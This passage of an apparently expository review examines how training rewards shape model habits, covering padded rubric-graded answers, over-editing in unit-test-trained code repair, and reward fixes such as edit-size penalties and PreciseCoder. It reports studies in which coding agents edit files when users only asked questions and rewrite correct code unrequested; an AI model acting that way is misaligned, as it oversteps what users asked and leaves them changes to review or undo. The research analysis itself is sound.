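The panel then compared the trained model's answers with the base model's, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

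| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

All three judges favoured the base model overall. The other runs showed the same pattern, and overall quality fell more under the weak judge. The trained model did best in the science run with the strong judge, but even there it won only 37.6% of comparisons without the rubric.

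The instructions for the comparison without a rubric probably widened the gap. Judges had to rate conciseness and score a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. They also had to base the correctness rating on the number of false claims rather than the proportion, so a model that makes three times as many claims at the same error rate will get a lower rating. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers meeting more presence-based criteria contained more incorrect claims, but the error rate was unrelated to the number of criteria met. A patient might reasonably object more to a long answer with four errors than to a short one with two, but the lower rating doesn't mean that training made each statement less reliable.

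The researchers warn that their explanation for the extra length rests on correlational evidence. Across checkpoints, answers to the same question tended to be longer when they met more presence-based criteria, with a correlation of 0.53, while absence-based criteria had no relationship with length. We would expect this pattern if the rubric's imbalance encouraged padding. But training changed many things at once, and a longer answer will meet more presence-based criteria whatever made it longer.

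Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the analysis on questions from HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to absence-based criteria. The effects were smaller, with the overall rating falling by only 0.24 points and length growing 1.7-fold instead of 2.8-fold. They consider this consistent with the more balanced rubrics. I don't think it supports their explanation, because the models never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges who gave these ratings didn't see them. The difference more likely comes from the questions. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same questions with more weight on absence-based criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues leave that to future work, and they ran each of their configurations only once.

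## What does optimisation add to code?

Scoring code is more objective than scoring pictures or essays, because a computer can run the code and check the result. Developers therefore often train coding models with reinforcement learning on unit tests. The reward for a repair is 1 if the repaired program passes every test and 0 otherwise. This reward can't favour flattery or bullet points, but it doesn't discourage needless edits.

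### Every passing repair earns the same reward

A one-character fix to a loop that stops one item short gets a reward of 1. A rewrite of the whole function gets the same reward if it passes the tests, so the extra edits don't reduce the reward.

GRPO doesn't change this, because it compares outputs only by their rewards. If all the repairs in a group pass, each reward equals the group's average and training favours none of them. If some fail, training favours all the passing ones equally, whatever their length.

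This reward can still make edits longer or shorter, because length may correlate with passing. Suppose half of a model's repairs change one line and pass 40% of the time, while the other half rewrite 20 lines and pass 60% of the time. Rewrites then make up 60% of the passing repairs, so training makes rewrites more common. Unrewarded traits spread in the same way in the toy policy of Soubki and colleagues. If short repairs passed more often, the same reward would make edits shorter.

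In *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026), two base models each wrote 16 repairs for every training problem. Shorter repairs were slightly more likely to pass, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.14, so the reward favoured short edits only weakly at the start of training. The reward also often gave no guidance, because every repair in a group got the same result. In one of the paper's training runs, all six repairs passed in 51% of groups and all six failed in 14%.

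### What unit-test training changed

Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to fix programs with a one-line bug, using GRPO and a unit-test reward. After the pass rate levelled off, the average edit on the training problems grew from 3.94 lines to 8.28. During training, the researchers gave the model 200 correct programs to "fix". It left 30.8% of them unchanged at the start and 20.5% by the end. The researchers conclude that a reward based only on tests is a root cause of over-editing.

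Results on new problems support only part of this conclusion. The researchers tested models of three sizes on 1,205 programs with a one-line bug and on 1,512 correct programs. In the table, precision is roughly the share of edited lines that were necessary to fix the bug. PreciseCoder, the researchers' own method, adds a reward for precise edits.

| Model | Passed tests | Precision | Lines edited | Correct programs left alone | Correct programs broken |
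|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, base model | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| 4B, unit tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| 4B, PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| 9B, base model | 41.2% | 43.9% | 13.7 | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| 9B, unit tests only | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 | 30.7% | 11.4% |
| 9B, PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 | 51.6% | 11.8% |
| 27B, base model | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 | 31.1% | 15.5% |
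| 27B, unit tests only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| 27B, PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% | 11.1% |

After unit-test training, the 4B and 9B models edited slightly fewer lines than their base models, and the 27B model edited slightly more. The growth in edit length during training therefore doesn't show that this reward makes edits longer than those of the base models.

Precision fell at all three sizes, by 2.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Precision can fall while the average edit gets shorter, for example if training removes a few very large rewrites but adds small needless changes to many other repairs. The evidence for a fall is not strong, though, because in a separate test of different reward weights, the 4B model trained on unit tests alone scored 33.4%, closer to the base model's 35.8%. The safer conclusion is that unit-test training raised the pass rate without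 making edits more precise.

The finding about correct programs holds up better. All three models left fewer of them unchanged after unit-test training. The prompt partly explains why the models edited correct code, since it asked for minimal edits but also described the code as buggy, but the base models received the same prompt. The researchers also tried a fairer prompt, which told the model to look for bugs first and return the code unchanged if it found none. Every model they tested then left more correct programs unchanged, but the gap remained. The base model left 68.3% unchanged and the unit-test-trained model 51.4% at 4B, compared with 71.0% and 51.5% at 9B, and 75.5% and 67.9% at 27B.

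The training data may contribute to unrequested changes as much as the reward does. Every training program contained a bug, so the models never earned a reward for returning a program unchanged. When Zhan and colleagues added 1,055 correct programs to the training set, the 4B and 9B models left 73.7% and 71.8% of the test programs unchanged. This result doesn't separate the two causes, because the reward for the added programs also penalised every changed line. If that reward had depended only on unit tests, a harmless rewrite of a correct program would have earned as much as leaving it unchanged.

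The unit-test-trained models made more needless edits than their base models, but with the original prompt they broke fewer correct programs at all three sizes.

### A clearer rise in edit size

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, found stronger evidence that edits grow. They trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing chips. Their measure, edit cost, is the number of lines inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of lines in the buggy program. When the models were rewarded only for correctness, edit cost rose along with accuracy and eventually passed 0.6, equivalent to changing 12 lines in a 20-line program.

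The researchers also counted the repairs that passed the tests with an edit no larger than the reference fix. For the 7B model on Verilog, the overall pass rate rose from 57.4% to 68.4%, but the share of all repairs that passed with such a small edit fell from 36.7% to 8.5%. Small edits therefore fell from 64% to 12% of passing repairs. This proportion fell for both models in both languages, with the smallest drop, from 70% to 53%, for the 7B model on Python.

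In one example, a function should round numbers to the nearest integer and round halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The buggy version rounded halves the wrong way, and swapping two function calls would have fixed it. The model trained for correctness alone replaced all the logic with a shorter version that turns −14.5 into −14 and no longer handles empty input. Besides adding unnecessary code, over-editing can therefore remove code that someone needed.

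The prompts may explain why these results are clearer than those of Zhan and colleagues, who instructed their models throughout training to make minimal edits. Ke and colleagues tested a similar instruction separately, as an alternative to training.

### What the extra edits contain

Line counts are a poor measure of what models add. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) studied these additions using 400 Python problems from an existing benchmark. They took the correct solution to each problem and introduced one or two small faults, such as changing `<` to `<=`, so that undoing the faults is a known minimal fix. Half of these fixes change a single token (here a word, number or symbol in the code), and none changes more than two lines.

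They measured excess editing as

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

where *C* is the corrupted program, *G* the correct one and *M* the model's repair. The distance *d* is the number of tokens that differ, divided by the length of the longer program. An excess of 0.2 means roughly that the model changed an extra fifth of the function.

In one case, GPT-5.4 fixed a one-line error by deleting five lines and inserting 60. The new lines checked the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Both this version and a one-line fix passed the same five tests.

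The researchers examined 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, from five frontier models. GPT-5.5 labelled the kinds of change in each repair, and one repair could have several:

- 64% added broad checks or fallbacks.
- 63% solved the task again in a different way instead of patching the code.
- 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects.
- 24% added features such as plots or reports.

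A bug can have more than one reasonable fix, so an excess isn't always a fault. A person checked 100 high-excess repairs without knowing which model wrote them. Of these, 79 had unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear.

The amount of extra code also depended on how the models interpreted the request. The original prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the word "complete" may have encouraged additions. When the researchers added "but keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess across 50 combinations of model and settings fell from 0.195 to 0.131. The pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the models didn't need the extra code to produce working repairs.

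This part of the study can't show why the models over-edit, because it compared finished products whose training differed and was mostly undisclosed. Extra input checks could come from a reward model that gives higher scores to thorough-looking code, or from example programs written for production use.

### Penalising the size of an edit

Ke and colleagues added a small penalty to the correctness reward. A failed repair still earns 0, while a passing one earns

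$$R = 1 - 0.05\,P$$

where *P* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for repairs that change more than the other passing repairs in the group. The penalty applies only when at least 80% of the group passes, so that a model still struggling to fix the bug isn't pushed to edit less.

The penalty never exceeds 5% of the reward, but its effect can be large. GRPO divides differences in reward by their spread within the group. If every repair in a group passes, only the penalty makes their rewards differ, and the division enlarges those differences.

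With the penalty, the 7B model passed the tests on 68.7% of Verilog problems, and nearly all of those repairs were minimal (68.1% of all attempts). On Python, it passed 91.2% of the time, and 81.6% of the time it did so with a minimal edit. Both pass rates were slightly higher than with the correctness reward alone, but raising the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the Python pass rate to 88.8%.

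### Rewarding only the lines that did the work

Zhan and colleagues argue that size is a poor thing to optimise, because it says so little about whether a repair works. They reward two other quantities:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{faults repaired}}{\text{faults in the program}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{edited lines needed for the repair}}{\text{all edited lines}}$$

To decide whether an edit repairs a particular fault, their program takes the reference repair, replaces its fix for that fault with the model's edit, and runs the tests. It then looks for the smallest part of the edit that still passes and counts those lines as needed, up to a few more than the reference fix used. It sets recall to 1 if the model's whole program passes.

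The two quantities combine into a single score, F₁, and the overall reward gives two thirds of the weight to the unit tests:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad R = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(\text{tests passed}) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,F_1$$

Take a program with two faulty lines and three possible repairs:

| Repair | Tests passed | Precision | Recall | F₁ | Reward |
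|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the two faulty lines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes ten lines, including the two faulty ones | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Corrects one faulty line and changes nothing else | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

A unit-test reward would score the first two repairs 1 and the third 0. The new reward gives the first two different scores and gives the third some credit for being half right.

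In training, the researchers scale the two parts of the reward, test results and F₁, separately within each group before adding them. This could let a failing repair with a high F₁ outrank a passing one with a low F₁, but weights of two thirds on tests and one third on F₁ prevent that in a group of six. After scaling, a passing repair leads a failing one by at least 2 on the tests, while two repairs in a group of *G* can differ by at most √(2*G*) on F₁, or about 3.46 when *G* is six. After weighting, the passing repair's lead on the tests is at least 1.33 and its largest possible deficit on F₁ is 1.15, so it always ranks higher.

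As the first table shows, models trained this way edited about three lines per problem. Their pass rates were close to those of models trained only on unit tests at 4B and 9B, and three points higher at 27B. The benefit extended to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from public Python projects. The 9B model resolved 32.7% of these issues, compared with 28.1% after unit-test-only training. Its successful patches changed 29% more lines than the developers' patches, compared with 58% more after unit-test-only training. The difference was smaller at 27B, where the figures were 42% and 47%. The untrained 27B model changed 62% more lines than the developers, so unit-test training again made patches smaller.

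A simple size penalty, proposed by Ke and colleagues, achieved most of the same reduction. When Zhan and colleagues trained their three models with it, the average edit was 3.7, 3.5 and 2.7 lines, and pass rates were 2 to 3 points below PreciseCoder's. It is also easier to use because it needs no reference repairs, whereas PreciseCoder needs one for every training problem and its checks add about 5–7% to training time.

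Adding only recall to the unit-test reward cut the 4B model's average edit from 13.8 lines to 3.8, even though recall doesn't penalise extra lines. This is probably because the model's edit must work inside the reference solution, and a complete rewrite often won't. Much of the over-editing may therefore come from rewriting code without locating the bug, rather than from small additions to a correct fix.

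The 9B PreciseCoder model's improvement on correct programs seems to come mostly from searching longer for bugs. The model rarely concluded that a program was fine. On 99% of the correct programs, it kept suggesting and rejecting possible bugs until it reached its reasoning limit, and it then left 52% of those programs unchanged. The base model reached the limit on only 51% of programs and left 55% of those unchanged. At 4B, the trained model also left more programs unchanged than the base model when both reached the limit.

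### Supervised training compared with reinforcement learning

A developer could also try to teach small edits by example. Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of doing this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** on the minimal fixes.
- **Filtered fine-tuning** on the model's own passing repairs, using the three smallest of eight attempts.
- **DPO**, with the smallest passing repair preferred to the largest.
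- **Reinforcement learning**, with a reward of 0.1 minus the excess *E* for passing repairs and −0.2 for failures.

Under the last of these, a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 earned less than a failed one. The researchers tested each model on 20 new kinds of fault as well as the kinds it had trained on. They also ran LiveCodeBench, a general programming test on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

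| Method | Passed, familiar faults | Passed, new faults | Excess edit, new faults | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the model to reverse particular faults. It showed very little excess editing on new faults, but that was measured only on the repairs that passed, which were fewer than half. Reinforcement learning produced much smaller edits than filtered fine-tuning or DPO at about the same pass rate, and it was the only method that didn't reduce general programming ability.

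The researchers also ran reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness alone. The excess on new faults was 0.189, nearly four times the 0.050 of the full reward, and the pass rate was lower, at 73.5%. This is good evidence that the edit term reduces over-editing, but not that the correctness reward increased it. The only published figure for the untrained model, 0.089, comes from an easier version of the test with one fault per program. The full method's excess on that version was 0.024, about half its excess on the harder one, so the untrained model might have scored close to 0.189 on the harder version.

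### Agents that edit when nothing needs changing

Coding agents, which can read and change files across a whole project, tend to write longer patches than developers do, but length alone is weak evidence of over-editing. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested 7,660 successful agent runs by removing pieces of each patch, and found that the agents' code was on average at least as necessary as developers' code. Cases where the code needs no change give clearer evidence. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) reports that even strong agents often modify code when the issue they were sent to fix has already been resolved. Telling them that they may leave the code alone helps, but they then also leave some partly fixed code unrepaired.

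In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). They used 50 short Java programs for standard algorithms and 10 highly graded pieces of student coursework. A language model played a novice developer who asked for more refactoring ten times in a row without saying what to change. Across five models, only 454 of 3,000 turns ended without an edit.

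On the algorithm programs, the changes agents made before first stopping totalled 8 to 31 times the length of the original code, depending on the model. Code quality improved mostly in the first turn. After that, complexity and other quality measures barely improved, while the parts of the programs became more dependent on one another. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on these programs, after about three turns on average, but later requests led it to change a further 6.7 times the original length.

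The simulated user kept asking for changes, so these edits weren't unrequested in the ordinary sense, even if a good colleague would have objected to a fifth refactor. Jiang and colleagues describe this user as "semi-adversarial" and a worst case, so the results don't show how much needless refactoring happens in normal use. They also didn't check whether the programs still worked afterwards.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a language model continue each one as the user. In one scenario, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and did not request any changes. Kimi K3 still edited files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

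In one session, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen to continue silently after an error, and whether this would create a duplicate task. The model agreed with the criticism and edited three files. When asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek V4 Pro built it. Some users would welcome this, since a pointed question can be a polite request. The researchers also chose only sessions in which an agent had written all the code, which may make that reading more natural. But a user who wanted only an explanation now has changes to review or undo.

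The judge model counted any edit to a file. A person reviewed ten of these cases and disagreed with the model's judgement on three, all of which changed only comments or documentation. Counting only changes to working code would therefore give lower rates, but ten cases are too few to estimate how much lower.

Neither study isolates reward as the cause, because neither compared versions of a model trained with different rewards. Jiang and colleagues base the connection to preference training on earlier research about chatbots that agree too readily. Lim and Neo cite a suggestion by Kimi K3's maker, Moonshot, that training on long tasks made the model too proactive, but they didn't test it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, identifies two plausible causes of wordy code in training: reward models that favour length, and a bias in GRPO that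 lengthens outputs, especially wrong ones. It found no study that tested either cause directly on code quality.

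## How can one tell whether an addition was needed or welcome?

An agent that edits files when asked only a question has probably done too much, but most additions are harder to judge. Researchers test them by comparing the output with the shortest one that would have done the job, removing the addition to see whether anything breaks, or asking people whether they wanted it.

These tests can give different results. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a loop that stops one item short. The agent rewrites the whole function and adds a test that checks the last item. Both are extra compared with a one-character fix. Judged by removal, the rewrite was needed, because restoring the old function brings back the bug, but the added test was not, because deleting it breaks nothing. A human reviewer might say the opposite, because the rewrite takes longer to check than the one-character fix and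 the added test will catch the bug if it returns.

### Comparing with the shortest sufficient answer

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduces YapBench, a benchmark of 304 requests that a very short answer can satisfy. Of these, 126 ask for a single fact and 118 for one line of code. The other 60, such as "42" or a row of dots, give the model almost nothing to work with.

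For each request, the researchers wrote a baseline, the shortest answer that would still be correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. They cut it until removing anything more would have made it wrong or unclear. If several short answers were possible, they chose the most common one, and they rewrote or dropped requests they kept disagreeing about. The baseline for a question about the largest planet in the solar system is "Jupiter", and the baseline for meaningless input is a brief request for clarification.

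The excess length of an answer is

$$\max(0,\; L - B)$$

where *L* is its length in characters, ignoring formatting marks, and *B* is the length of the baseline. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, the baseline is the single character "0". One answer added the temperature in Fahrenheit and a note about pressure and impurities. It came to 147 characters, an excess of 146. The researchers took each model's median excess for each kind of request and averaged the three medians.

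| Model | Unclear input | Single fact | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest average of the 76 models, and GLM-4.5 had the highest. A model could be brief with one kind of request and wordy with another. GPT-5 added almost nothing to factual answers but a few sentences when the input was unclear, while GPT-4o padded mostly around code.

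Newer models tended to have higher excess, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models from 2025 or earlier, which is weak enough to be due to chance. Average output length has grown quickly since 2023, but this benchmark gives little evidence that padding on simple requests has grown with it.

An excess-length score also rises in proportion to the length of an addition, whether the addition is helpful or harmful. When asked for the largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that low precipitation, not heat, defines a desert. Without the explanation, a reader who expected the Sahara might think the answer was a mistake. When asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury, but added that Pluto has a larger diameter than Mercury, although the diameters it gave were 4,879 km for Mercury and 2,377 km for Pluto.

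### Answers that readers find padded but prefer to read

The baselines in YapBench reflect the researchers' view of what is sufficient. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead used answers that had satisfied a real questioner. They took 363 questions from Stack Overflow, a programming site where the person who asked can mark one reply as accepted. The questions were about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design chips. They gave each question to one of four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, and 19 engineers compared the model's answer with the accepted one.

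| Judgement | Accepted human answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant, for example with several overlapping solutions | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| Padded with background or summaries | 5.8% | 69.1% |
| Preferred for readability | 35.1% | 58.3% |

The engineers judged the remaining 6.6% of readability comparisons to be ties. The percentages for padding and readability add up to more than 100, so at least about 27% of the model answers must have been both padded and preferred.

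An answer can be easy to read and still contain material the reader didn't want. An engineer, for example, may like the headings and clear explanations but wish the model had settled on one solution. Even with the extra material, the engineers judged that 49.0% of the answers missed some or all of the accepted answer's main content, though a different solution may be just as valid.

The design probably exaggerates the difference in redundancy. The engineers could see which answer came from a model, and only one engineer judged each question, although a second re-rated a subset and agreed 91.5% of the time. Accepted answers are also a selected sample, since questioners chose them. Offering two fixes is more reasonable when a model can't determine which one suits the user's circuit.

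Hu and colleagues also had a group of AI agents shorten the answers, and checked the deleted passages against the accepted answers. For the two models they examined, 97.4% and 98.7% of the deletions removed information that the accepted answer also left out. This is a weak test of whether the passages should have been removed, because accepted answers are so short that most deletions would pass it. A judge model rated the shortened answers higher, but the engineers didn't say whether they preferred the shortened versions.

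### Removing one piece of a patch at a time

Code allows a more direct test, because a computer can run the program again without the addition. Goel and colleagues call their version Delta Residue Attribution. It has four steps:

1. A program replays the agent's recorded edits on the original files and notes which step last wrote each line. The researchers discard the run if the result doesn't match the patch that the agent submitted.
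2. The program splits the patch into units. A unit is a continuous block of changed lines, or a whole file that the agent created or deleted. Each unit counts as code, tests, documentation, configuration or formatting.
3. The program traces each unit to the step that last changed it. Simple rules and a judge model label the step as debugging, fixing or cleaning up.
4. The program takes out one unit, leaves the rest in place and reruns the task's tests. If a test fails, the unit counts as needed. If they all pass, it counts as unneeded.

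The researchers illustrate this with a function that should return nothing when given an empty date but raises an error instead. An agent's patch contains the fix, an input type check, a debugging message and a renamed variable. The tests fail only when the fix is removed, so only one of the four changes is needed.

They applied the method to 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly involve building new features.

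On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines outside test files as the developers did, and for code alone the ratio was 0.86. The ratio is 2.33 with test files included, but that figure counts only the models' tests, because the benchmark stores the developers' tests separately.

Tests made up 61% of the extra edits, code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments and formatting 5%. Every change to a test counts as extra here because the benchmark resets the test files before grading, so removing a test change can't show whether it was needed. On DeepSWE, code made up 58% of the extra edits and tests 26%.

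Many of the added tests were useful. When the researchers put small artificial bugs into the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. But some tests only added to the excess. In patches that changed tests and also contained unneeded code, 37.8% of the test units referred to something that existed only in the unneeded code.

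### Why the comparison with developers reverses

On average, 11.3% of the code units in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 13.6% for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more. On DeepSWE, the average shares were 20.3% for agents and 21.5% for developers.

"Unneeded" here means only that removing the code doesn't change the results of the task's tests, which cover a limited range of inputs. The researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts to try other inputs. In 89% of cases, removing an "unneeded" unit changed what the program did, for example whether an unusual input caused an error.

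The researchers also ran the scripts on the developers' versions to find out whether the developers had wanted the same behaviour. For 35.5% of the units, the developer's version behaved like the agent's full patch, so the researchers reclassified those units as needed. For 44.6%, it behaved like the patch without the unit, so the agent had added behaviour that the developer had not. Most of the other units made no difference to any script.

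The table shows how the share of needed code on SWE-bench Verified depends on the definition.

| What counts as needed | Agents | Developers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that the task's tests need | 88.7% | 86.4% | +2.3 |
| The same, plus code that makes the program behave like the developer's version | 92.5% | 97.0% | −4.5 |
| The same as the first row, plus any code that changes behaviour | 97.8% | 97.0% | +0.8 |

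The change from +2.3 to −4.5 points results partly from how the check works. The developer's version is the standard, so any developer code that affects behaviour automatically counts as needed, while an agent's code must match what the developer did. An agent would lose credit for sensibly handling an empty file if the developer forgot to. The definition in the last row applies the same test to developer and agent code, but it is too broad because it accepts every unrequested change in behaviour.

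The size of a patch is poor evidence of over-editing. Most of the extra material on SWE-bench Verified was tests and documentation, and the agents changed slightly fewer lines of code than the developers. The removal test identified code outside every function the developer had touched moderately well, while the size of a unit did no better than chance.

The agents may still have over-edited. The scripts found 1,586 units with behaviour that the developer's version lacked, about one for every four patches. Some may be improvements, but somebody has to review them. The agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code in steps meant to fix the problem and only 4% in debugging steps, so little of it was leftover debugging code. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code.

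Removal also misses excess inside a code unit. If a patch has only one unit, taking it out restores the original bug, so the patch scores 100% whether the agent changed one character or rewrote the function. Half of the developers' patches had only one unit. When only patches with at least two were counted, the agents' deficit against the developer's version grew from 4.5 to 11 points. Zhu and colleagues compared repairs with a known minimal fix, so they could detect needless rewrites that removal would miss. Their finding that models over-edit is compatible with the results here.

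Removing one unit at a time can also mislead. If two checks guard against the same error, removing either one does no harm, so both look unneeded even though the program needs one of them. An unrequested function can look needed because other unrequested code calls it.

Users don't have the benchmark's hidden tests, so Goel and colleagues tried methods that work without them, again using the developer's version to decide what was needed. When they asked models to justify each part of their patches and drop what they couldn't justify, 65.7% of the dropped code was unneeded, but the models found only 35.5% of all the unneeded code. Another method removed code whenever the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it. This removed 67.3% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the code it removed was needed, and only 89.1% of the patches still solved the task.

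The study doesn't show whether reviewers would want the unneeded code removed, because the researchers have planned human ratings but not yet collected them. They cite a study by the evaluation group METR in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. Passing the tests therefore doesn't guarantee that a patch is welcome, but maintainers can reject one for many reasons besides extra code.

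### What votes reveal about length and formatting

Arena's votes come from the people who made the requests, which is an advantage over the engineers' ratings. But each vote applies to the whole answer rather than to a particular addition. Style control, the adjustment that lowered the experimental Llama 4 Maverick in Arena's ranking, estimates how much length and formatting affect the votes.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that started the site, explains how it works. For each vote, a program compares the two answers' length and their numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. For a feature *f*, the difference is

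$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A 20-token gap becomes 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The program rescales these differences to make their effects comparable, then estimates each model's strength and each feature's effect together.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
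| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two models are equally strong, the one whose answer is longer by one rescaled unit has a 56% chance of winning, while the same lead in lists gives only a 51% chance. Lists appear more than three times as influential when the calculation leaves out length, presumably because longer answers contain more lists. When the calculation included all four features, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

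These figures date from August 2024, and both the models and the voters' requests have changed since. The approach is still in use, and Arena has applied it to other influences on votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. Those votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added terms to correct for both. Another comparison site corrects for length, formatting and loading time, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

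Because the adjustment can't separate padding from useful detail, LMSYS says that it hopes to run randomised trials.

The matched pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues come closer to such a trial. Their results look almost opposite, since people favoured structured answers but usually chose the shorter answer in a pair. The comparison is loose because the requests and voters were different. A plausible explanation is that longer answers on Arena often contain more information, whereas the pairs were rewrites of one answer, so the longer version had less to add. If so, voters like the extra information more than the length itself.

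### Do image scorers undervalue detail?

Some researchers think that image scorers have the opposite fault from rewarding embellishment. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that popular scorers rate richly detailed pictures too low. They trace this to CLIP, the model on which many scorers build, and describe its score as roughly

$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{T\,(S + E)}}$$

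where *T* is the information in the request, *S* is the information that the picture shares with it, and *E* is whatever else the picture contains. If *T* and *S* are both 4, raising *E* from 5 to 12 lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.5. A mug in beautiful light would then score below a flat drawing of a mug, although both fulfil the request. The formula is an analogy, since CLIP doesn't calculate these quantities.

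To test the idea, the researchers had language models add descriptions of style and detail to 800 short requests. Six image generators then made pictures from both the short and the detailed versions. With every generator, CLIP, PickScore, ImageReward and HPS all gave lower average scores to the pictures made from the detailed requests.

Most of the drops were small for the scorers trained on human preferences. PickScore's average fell by 0.29 points with the oldest generator and by 0.02 to 0.12 with the others. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.29 means the plainer picture has a 57% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 0.02 is practically a tie.

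A larger test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The researchers made 360,000 pictures from enriched requests and compared each with a picture that a user had preferred in an earlier vote. PickScore gave the enriched picture the higher score 75.4% of the time, HPS 71.6% and ImageReward 58.0%. The enriched pictures came from a newer generator and may have been better in other ways, but these scorers clearly don't penalise detail in general. The researchers also report that training a generator with PickScore added detail but distorted colours and style.

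The claim about human taste also needs better evidence. In the larger test, the researchers labelled the enriched pictures as preferred because of how they had made them, without asking anyone to vote, so a scorer that chose the other picture was automatically counted as wrong. In a separate small study, ten people compared pictures for 300 requests. A generator trained with the researchers' own scorer for visual quality beat the original generator 70.9% of the time, and a version trained with a combined scorer beat the PickScore-trained generator 71.4% of the time. People therefore liked the results, but the pictures differed in more than their amount of detail.

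These findings count against the broad claim that image scorers always reward embellishment, and CLIP may even discourage it. The findings are much weaker evidence about added objects, such as flowers beside a mug, because the enriched requests added lighting, texture and atmosphere, and the researchers filtered out unrelated subjects. People can also like rich pictures in general without wanting extra detail in a catalogue photo, which is why Ban and colleagues separated strict requests from open ones.

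The ten people in this study also judged requests they hadn't written, and Kirstain and colleagues found that such outsiders often misjudge which picture a user prefers. A better test would show the person who asked for the mug the same picture with and without the flowers.

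## How can a habit be traced to the reward that caused it?

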